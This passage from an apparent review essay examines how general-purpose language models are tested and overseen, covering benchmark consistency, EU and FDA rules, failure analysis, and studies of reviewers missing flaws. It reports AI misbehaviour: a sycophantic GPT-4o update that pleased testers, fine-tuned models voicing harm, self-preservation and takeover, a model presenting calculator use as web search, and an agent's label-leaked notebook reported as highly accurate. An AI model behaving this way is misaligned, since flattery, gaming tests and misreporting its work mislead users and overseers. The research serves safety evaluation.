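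This inference is much less safe for a model, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) showed by testing 18 models on easy questions. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but require the same skill. Every model attempted every prompt six times. The researchers used these attempts to calculate the chance of a correct answer on a single try and the chance of answering all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

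The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the consistency score. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family. Small differences in single-try accuracy also became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

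Success on three nearly identical prompts was weak evidence about the fourth. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the four-prompt families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly all six times. A model that lacked a skill should tend to fail all four prompts that need it. The consistency score was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would have been if the four prompts had been unrelated. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three prompts only 11 times in total.

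The results also show that repeating a prompt may not give a tester another independent test. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and 97.5% correctly four times out of four, so asking it the same question again revealed almost nothing new. The rule of three applies only to independent tests, and someone who asks this model 500 questions six times each has closer to 500 of those than 3,000. Repetition is more useful with less consistent models. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model sometimes got right.

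Different types of question were also hard for models and for people. Across 19 types, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. An examiner or reviewer who concentrates on what people find difficult may therefore miss the tasks on which models fail.

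These results do not give failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had already made at least one model fail. They also do not show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody tested people on the variants. On the original prompts, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models, even though the researchers kept only families whose original prompt at least three of four people had solved.

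One result supports the exam approach. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or joint first in all four broad categories of question, so models that do better than others in one area do tend to do better in other areas too. A common exam could help a hospital choose between models, but it would be much weaker evidence that the chosen model can safely do a task the exam left out. The FDA's proposed benchmarks would at least include repeated runs and reworded questions, which could expose some of the inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found.

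### When the model changes after the test

Testing a device built on another company's model differs from examining a doctor, because the model's developer can update or withdraw it after the test. Kelly and colleagues encountered this during their study. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose their prompts, but Google retired it before the final evaluation and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave the older model out of their results.

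Updates often improve a model. Claude Fable 5.1 had a consistency score of 49.7%, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. But a model with a better average can still do worse on a particular task, and finding no failures in tests of the old version does not limit how often the new one might fail. Reviewers who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong may also have to learn where the new one does.

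The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. Covington mentions contracts with the model's developer and technical controls as possibilities. In 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a fixed set of tests every night. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, if an update makes a model fail on 4% of cases of one type, 75 tests of that type have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the new failure rate is 1%, the chance is about 53%. Running the same 75 tests the next night adds little if the model keeps failing on the same prompts.

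The FDA has also suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would describe the model and commit to announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications. According to Innolitics, the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

### Can intended use supply the missing boundary?

Device law also limits what a maker must test by tying risk assessment to the use the maker declares. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers are supposed to define the intended use first, then estimate its risks, reduce them, and monitor what remains, so every later step depends on that definition. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that this process breaks down for medical language models, even when the maker has adapted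 the model to a medical task.

One example is a tool for general practitioners who suspect lung cancer. The doctor uploads a patient's notes and chest X-ray and asks the model a question. The maker intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms. One doctor asks for a report on signs of lung cancer. Another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers that too. The tool is now distinguishing between several lung diseases, which the maker did not set out to validate.

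This makes the later steps harder. Suppose the model sometimes invents symptoms that are not in the patient's notes. The maker has to estimate how likely this is and how much harm it would do, but both depend on which disease the doctor asked about. Further training may correct some mistakes about lung cancer but leave the model inventing symptoms of pneumonia. Onitiu and colleagues want makers to reverse the order, first exploring what the model can do and which questions and users it might attract, and then using the results to define the intended use.

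Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, reply that the problem is less new than it looks. Doctors have long used drugs and devices "off-label", for purposes regulators have not authorised, and regulators have had to decide how much of this to leave to medical judgement. Smith and Price accept that language models have a wider range of capabilities and that open-ended conversation makes it harder to distinguish what a tool can do from what it is for. But they doubt that anyone could separate the foreseeable uses of such a flexible tool from its actual ones. They think that trying to cover so many possibilities in advance could make regulation "unworkable", and they expect health systems to do much of the work of understanding how the models are used in practice.

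They are right that untested uses are an old problem. An off-label use is a type of task with no tests behind it, whether the product is a drug or a language model. The important difference may be how easily the user notices. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unlisted condition can check the label and knows that the use is off-label. If she types "lung abscess" instead of "lung cancer" into a language model, she gets an equally fluent answer in the same format and may not realise that she has gone beyond the intended use. Neither paper measures how often this happens, and knowing that would help a lot to settle the dispute.

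A maker can also build the boundary into the product. Innolitics describes an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in December 2025 as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Patients can phrase things as they like, but the protocol limits what the device can decide, so testers have a bounded set of decisions to sample.

The EU AI Act also relies on intended purpose. Article 14 requires human oversight that prevents or reduces the risks of a high-risk system when people use it for its intended purpose or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The European Parliament's research service explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Article 14 therefore does not apply to a general-purpose model itself, but it does apply to a system built from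 the model for a high-risk purpose.

The duty to design oversight may fall to a customer. Suppose an employer buys a general chatbot for writing emails, then makes it the company's tool for ranking job applicants. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's legal duties. The employer would then be responsible for designing the oversight of a model it did not build, and might not realise that its duties had changed.

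The two sets of rules also have different start dates. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to follow on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Amendments that entered into force six days before that date, according to the National Law Review, postponed these rules to December 2027, and those for medical devices to August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says they only give Brussels more time.

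One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which makers can follow to show they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

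## Can the ways a general-purpose model fails be listed in advance?

Reviews of narrow tools rely on a list of the ways a tool can fail, and the standard method for writing one is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military introduced FMEA in the late 1940s, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices still use versions of it. Examining FMEA is therefore a good way to find out when such a list can be complete.

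### Failure mode and effects analysis

A team breaks a product into components or steps. For each one, the team writes down every way it could fail and what would happen next. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the team expects the failure. Detection is how likely the existing checks are to miss it, so a 10 means almost certainly nobody would notice in time. The team multiplies the three scores and starts with the failures that score highest. For each failure, it adds a check or changes the design, then scores the failure again.

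For a program that scores mammograms, part of the analysis might look like this (the scores are only illustrative):

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a small cancer in dense tissue | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 | Second radiologist reads all dense mammograms |
| Scores a blurred image as normal | 8 | 4 | 3 | 96 | Software rejects poor images |
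| Attaches the score to the wrong patient | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 | Software matches patient numbers |
| Flags an old scar | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 | Radiologist compares earlier mammograms |

Multiplying the scores is a crude way to rank failures, because a deadly failure that is rare and easy to spot (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a minor one that scores 4 on every scale (64). The detection score is also often the team's guess about how well its own reviewers will spot the failure. That guess may be too optimistic, given how many errors reviewers missed in the experiments with mammograms and heart sounds.

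Even so, the ways this program's output can be wrong can be listed almost completely. The program produces only a score, which can be missing, too high, too low or attached to the wrong patient. This is true even when the cause is one nobody foresaw, such as a new scanner or an unusual implant. A hospital can therefore count missed cancers and false alarms without knowing what caused them.

Suppose the hospital uses a general-purpose model to read a patient's notes and draft the discharge letter to the family doctor. A hospital doctor checks the draft and signs it. Some failures are easy to list, such as inventing a diagnosis, copying a dose wrongly or mixing up two patients. The hospital can check every drug and dose against its prescribing record.

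Omissions are harder to list. If the notes contain 200 facts, the letter can leave out one fact in 200 ways and two facts in 19,900 ways. Some omissions matter only in pairs. A family doctor can work out that a patient has started a blood thinner from either the drug list or the advice about bleeding, so the letter can safely leave out one of them but not both. The team could add a single row for "leaves out something important", but the severity would range from trivial to fatal depending on what was missing. To check for such omissions, someone would have to read all the notes and decide what the letter should contain, which is most of the work of writing it.

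A letter can also mislead when every sentence is true. A shadow on the lung that needs another scan in six weeks might appear only in the last line, after two paragraphs about a sprained wrist. A junior doctor's note of "possible pneumonia" might become "treated for pneumonia", which is accurate but sounds much more certain. Kasneci and Kasneci call this second problem "uncertainty laundering", where a system turns weakly supported material into a polished document and leaves out the doubts.

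The harm also depends on who reads the letter. "Continue usual medication" is clear to a doctor who has known the patient for ten years, and dangerous for the patient when the reader is a temporary doctor who finds two conflicting drug lists. FMEA gives each failure one severity score, but this instruction would need a different score for each reader.

Letters that doctors write themselves have all these faults too, and no hospital tries to list every way a doctor might phrase something badly. Hospitals rely on the doctor having read the notes and chosen what to include. A doctor who signs a model's draft may have seen only what the model included. Failures are even harder to list for agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, developers design them to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions.

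### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened, first *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

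OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several "reward signals" and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. For this update, the company combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

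Before a release, OpenAI ran several kinds of check:

- Standard sets of test questions covered subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The results for this update generally looked good.
- Safety tests looked mostly for harm that a malicious user could do with the model. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other users'. They seemed to like it.
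- Staff who knew OpenAI's written standards for model behaviour spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that it "felt" slightly off.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A few people felt uneasy about the update despite its good test results. OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

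The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

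OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try updates early. Because it had expected this update to be minor and had not announced it in advance, it planned to announce even subtle changes in future.

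OpenAI had anticipated sycophancy. Its written standards explicitly discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. An FMEA form would have listed the failure but shown no check for it. A long list of possible failures offers little protection if the developer can't turn each one into a test, and a model that does many things needs many tests.

The A/B test was also badly suited to this failure, because a model that pleases people too much will score well on a test of whether people are pleased. An FMEA might have missed the cause as well, because it usually examines one component at a time, and each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself.

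The only warning before release came from people's own judgement, which is a point in favour of human review. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often did, blocking releases on such feelings would stop many good updates. Neither account includes that figure or the size of the increase in sycophancy.

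### When training on one task changes others

OpenAI was trying to change ChatGPT's personality, but experiments have found that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour even in unrelated conversations.

In the first of these, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on about 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model then answered unrelated questions by talking about harming people, preserving itself and taking over the world. A version trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

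Schreiber and Goldstein note that the headline rate of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Wrong advice in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are more likely to overlook subtle errors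 in training data.

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on one task can change its answers on unrelated subjects, and testing only that task will miss those changes. A garage that fine-tunes a model on repair manuals containing errors would naturally test it on questions about repairs. Even if it found and accepted a few bad answers about brakes, it would have no reason to ask the model about money. Retraining a mammogram program may make its scores worse, but it can't affect answers on other subjects because the program only scores mammograms.

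Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation and found a pattern of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. One interpretation is that the model learns to play the sort of character who would give bad advice, then plays that character in other contexts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as an open question and cites evidence that the training material affects the kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice recommend harmful things directly.

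Later replications make the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, then compared how the two versions of each model completed 240 neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of one large model wrote about ending the friendship, and the insecure version wrote about going after the person with a gun. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Those two were very large, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

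Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can usually avoid the misalignment by stopping training earlier. The models mostly learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Early stopping is a useful remedy, but it still requires tests outside the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein knew when to stop because they had tested the models on unrelated questions throughout training. Someone who watched only the coding results would have seen steady improvement and carried on. The choice of unrelated questions matters too. General alignment or truthfulness got worse in 15 runs, but both got worse in only five of them, so a developer who tracked one could easily miss a decline in the other. Early stopping worked much less well for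 models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of the task without the misalignment, though here the test questions about harm and safety overlapped with the training material.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. They also questioned reports that a little training on good data quickly reverses it. Wang and colleagues had suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with just 200 harmless examples, but in Rao and colleagues' experiments most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

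Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such problems. When Wang and colleagues used data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The risk in practice may be small, but the effect is very difficult to predict from a description of the task because it varies with the size of the model, the random seed and the length of the examples.

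### Listing outcomes instead of failures

Safety engineers deal with the problem of endless possible failures by listing the outcomes they can't accept and working backwards from them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one such method, system-theoretic process analysis. It treats accidents as the result of interactions between machines, people and organisations, a view Kasneci and Kasneci also adopt for AI.

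The analysts first list losses, such as a patient's death, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who instructs whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, they ask what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, stopped too soon, or went on too long. They work out how each of these failures could happen and add constraints to prevent it.

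For the discharge letter, one loss is that a patient bleeds to death because the family doctor didn't know about a new blood thinner and never received the instruction to monitor the patient. The analysts don't need to know whether the model left the drug out, buried it on the second page or described it in a way the doctor misread. They can cover thousands of possible omissions with one safeguard by having the hospital's prescribing system send every medication change to the family doctor separately, in a fixed format, and require a reply.

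The approach works well here because the hospital knows what the letter is for and has a second, more reliable channel for the critical information. A general chatbot often has neither a known purpose nor a second channel. A list of unacceptable outcomes could include "a user makes a disastrous decision after the model encourages it", but the conversation is the product, so there may be no separate system that can block that outcome. OpenAI would still have needed a way to recognise sycophancy when it occurred. Outcome lists are therefore most useful to organisations that have already narrowed what they use a model for.

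### Forecasting rare failures

If a developer can recognise a failure but has never seen it in testing, statistics may still help estimate how often it will happen. Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens once a day, on average, in a service that answers a million queries a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, because of such wide use, behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

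A model's answers vary, so it can respond safely to the same request many times and then respond harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A tester who tries each request once would miss almost all of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

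Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale. They first estimate the probability p that the model responds to each test query with the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that the worst query's score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

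Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing instructions for a poison, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The developer would have good reason to worry about a failure that may never have appeared in the test.

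Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a serious problem, but not to certify that a model is safe. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time.

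Angell and colleagues estimate p with fewer samples by altering a model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version, which produces harmful answers much more often. They give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates p, the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would usually find no failures that rare. But they also found that harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far too low for another.

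Both methods need someone to name the failure first, because a program or a person has to decide whether each answer is an example of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries resemble the ones users will send. A developer could have used their method to forecast sycophancy in April 2025 only if it had already decided to measure sycophancy.

### Searching without a list

Red-teaming is the usual way to look for failures that nobody has named. People or other models try to make a model misbehave, and when the search is open-ended they can follow any promising lead and find failures that no specification would have mentioned. But red-teamers don't sample queries at random, so a month without finding a failure doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that deliberately optimising for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in use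 and miss others that are common enough to occur.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a more systematic search. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response, and has the new model write a replacement. Nobody has to invent test questions, because they come from users. An automated auditor then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, and other programs count the known kinds.

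The full study in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations. The simulation correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed substantially between models. OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts did so in seven. But in a planned test on GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed.

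The simulation would also have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI knows of from this period. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence, because it is a single, fairly common failure and they ran the audit after the fact. They later predicted that GPT-5.4 would do the same thing in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. They blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real service, which better engineering could reduce.

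The method will still miss some failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen about 5,000 times a day. The simulation also replaces only one response per conversation, and a single flattering reply may look harmless to an auditor. In its first account of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI blamed a failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

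That leaves some failures for users to discover. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that "unknown unknowns" will appear only after release, and proposes having a model search users' responses for them. OpenAI has turned failures it observed in use into new tests, and reports that models that improved on those tests behaved more safely afterwards. Searching users' responses should work well when people complain or correct the model. It is less likely to catch a failure that users enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic model mainly because the users who tried it liked it.

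## Can someone review work they could not have done?

A hospital that buys a mammogram program gives it to radiologists, who could read the mammograms themselves. A general-purpose model is available to anyone who can write a prompt, and many people use it for work they don't know how to do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, cite an analysis that found 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks outside the user's occupation. These users have to review the model's output, but the assumption that the reviewer is an expert is false for them. The number of errors they can still catch depends on how they check the output.

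### Four ways to check

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a model whether she can end her lease early. The model writes a two-page memo advising that clause 14 lets her leave with six months' notice. It cites a court case and puts the cost at £18,000.

The most thorough check is to redo the work. A property lawyer could read the lease, look up the law, reach her own answer and compare it with the memo. This can reveal any kind of error, including something the memo left out, but the restaurant owner can't do it. Even an expert benefits only if she trusts her own answer when it differs from the memo's. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who answered first often abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's recommendation.

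The owner can also check parts of the memo against their sources. She can open the lease at clause 14 and search for the court case, which takes no legal training and would expose an invented quotation. But if tenants who have missed a payment lose the right to leave under clause 22, she probably won't find out, because nothing in the memo gives her a reason to look there.

Checking for consistency takes even less knowledge of the field. The owner can confirm that six months' rent at £3,000 a month is £18,000, and she can see whether the memo's conclusion matches its reasoning. She can also put the question to another company's model. These checks only find errors that produce a contradiction, so if both models overlook clause 22, their answers will agree. Asking the same model again helps little if it repeats its mistakes, as the most consistent model in Kelly and colleagues' tests usually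 did.

Finally, she can judge the memo by surface signs, such as confident wording, neat headings and the right legal vocabulary. These signs are some evidence of expertise when the author is human, because a person who writes like a property lawyer probably is one. Relins and Birks point out that a colleague's reasoning gives at least some indication of whether the conclusion is right, whereas a model's persuasiveness is independent of its reliability and may even be inversely related to it.

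A reviewer working outside her own field can catch false quotations, arithmetic errors and contradictions, but she is poorly placed to notice what is missing or to judge whether the memo gives each fact the right weight.

### Does checking mean redoing?

Relins and Birks think the problem is just as serious for experts. A reviewer of a narrow tool adds context to a score and doesn't have to check how the tool reached it. When a general-purpose model summarises a case file, it produces the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written. To find an error, she must already know the correct analysis or work it out herself, so either she didn't need the model or it has saved her no work.

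One paper concludes that police forces and other public services can't have both the promised saving and the promised safety, because the automation on offer is "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed". It recommends that police forces stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have evidence about how the models behave on specific policing tasks.

Checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it, though the argument assumes the two take about the same. A school timetable without clashes can take days to build but only minutes to check. A computer can check a formal proof that took years to find.

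How long it takes to check a model's answer depends largely on the kind of claim it contains. An officer can confirm in a minute that a victim mentions a knife on page 212 of a 400-page file, as the model's answer states. But if the answer is that nothing in the file suggests a weapon, the officer has to read all 400 pages. A summary implies that nothing important was left out, which is why it is so hard to check a discharge letter for omissions.

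The argument is therefore strong for summaries, risk assessments and decisions about which cases are urgent, where the right answer depends on all the material and how much weight each part gets. These are the tasks Relins and Birks mainly have in mind. The argument is weak when the reviewer can look up or test the answer, as when a model extracts dates or finds a document. Programming is in between. Tests take little effort to run, but Relins and Birks cite work by Rein (2025) in which programs that passed automated tests were often still unfit for use.

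The argument also sets too high a standard, because people make mistakes when they do the work themselves. Suppose an officer takes an hour to write a summary and leaves out something important 5% of the time. A model's drafts do so 10% of the time. If the officer spends 15 minutes checking each draft, catches half of these omissions and introduces no errors, 5% of summaries will be faulty. The police force gets the same error rate in a quarter of the time. If the officer catches only a fifth of the omissions, 8% will be faulty, and the force has given up some safety to save time. The force would have to measure the detection rate to know which of these happens. It would also need to know which omissions the officer misses, since a quick check may miss the most serious ones.

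One medical trial shows how little time a model can save when experts keep thinking a case through. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six written cases to diagnose, with or without a language model. Physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case and had a median score of 76%, compared with 565 seconds and 74% for those without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians had access to better answers than their own but gained little accuracy or time from them. This fits Relins and Birks' argument, though the physicians may also have been inexperienced with the model, which was then quite new.

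### A finished notebook with a hidden flaw

Ma and colleagues tested a situation closer to the one Relins and Birks describe, with reviewers who ranged from experts to beginners. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to do a data-science task with a coding agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The task was to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company, and to present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. A US software company had used the same task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI.

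The task's data do not record who left, as stated in the instructions, so someone has to construct a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the instructions, it built the substitute from the same columns it then used to make predictions, which data scientists call label leakage. For example, an agent might count everyone who works long hours and has few meetings as having left, then "predict" departures from hours and meetings. The program then only recovers the agent's own rule, so its reported accuracy of about 90% or more is not evidence about real resignations.

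Fifteen participants submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of the notebooks had the leak. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four counted as experts on a survey of their data-science experience and confidence. Only two people in the study recognised or deliberately avoided the leak, and both were data scientists.

The notebooks looked complete and reported high accuracy, so they gave no obvious sign of a problem. Asking the AI to check its own work didn't help. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks without discovering the leak.

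The results also showed the conflict between speed and safety. Four participants, all experts, questioned the agent's output critically and steered it. In half an hour, they completed an average of only 16% of the required work, compared with 79% for the nine who reviewed the output superficially. The work they did produce scored 62% for soundness, compared with 52% for the superficial reviewers, but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance. Over several days, the gap in completed work might be much smaller.

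Expertise helped participants understand their programs only if they applied it while working with the agent. When the researchers asked participants how their own programs worked, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent, and one of them ran out of time before reviewing the final output.

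Participants then reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most noticed errors stated openly in the text, and 70% objected that the analysis excluded people who had not adopted the software being studied. But almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a claim with its evidence. For example, no participant pointed out that the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean.

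This complicates any plan that relies on easy partial checks, because reviewers may not make a check even when they can. The claim and the number were in the same document, and comparing them takes only basic statistics, so several of these participants must have been able to do it.

A manager also could not have relied on the participants' confidence. Those who trusted AI more beforehand tended to be more confident in their output (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their notebooks higher. The results come from 20 people doing one task at one company, so Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies.

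### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A reviewer can also reject a bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it. That may be enough to keep the answer from being used, but not to correct it. If she reacted to something superficial, such as a clumsy sentence, she may accept the same mistake when a model words it better.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) created a way to measure this. They collected long solutions to difficult problems, some correct and some flawed, and had experts identify the errors. They then tested how often AI models, and in some fields other human experts, could find the same errors. Lojban, in the table below, is a constructed language with a strict grammar, and few people know it.

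| Material | Errors that human experts named | Errors that the best model named |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Answers about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Answers about US contract and evidence law | 59% | 82% |
| Answers about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 26% | 40% |

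Experts were much better at telling good arguments about programs from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong. They scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of sound arguments a reviewer accepts with the share of accepted arguments that are sound, but they named the actual error in only 60% of the flawed arguments. The most difficult arguments had the right conclusion about whether a program was sound or faulty but a bad reason for it. Reviewers who agree with a conclusion seem to examine the reasoning less closely, or at least to miss more of its errors. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in AI models.

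On the medical questions, the clinician did badly at both tasks. The clinician's F1 score was 0.55, compared with about 0.44 for someone who accepted every answer. That result comes from one person answering questions chosen because they were hard for AI models, so it doesn't show that clinicians in general miss two-thirds of errors. The surgery figure of 85% comes from a majority vote of three clinicians. Some of the low figures may also reflect disagreement about how to describe an error, since another AI model judged whether two descriptions matched.

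Reviewers in these tests at least knew they were looking for errors. In ordinary work, reviewers usually have another job to do, and the model's answer is supposed to help them with it.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

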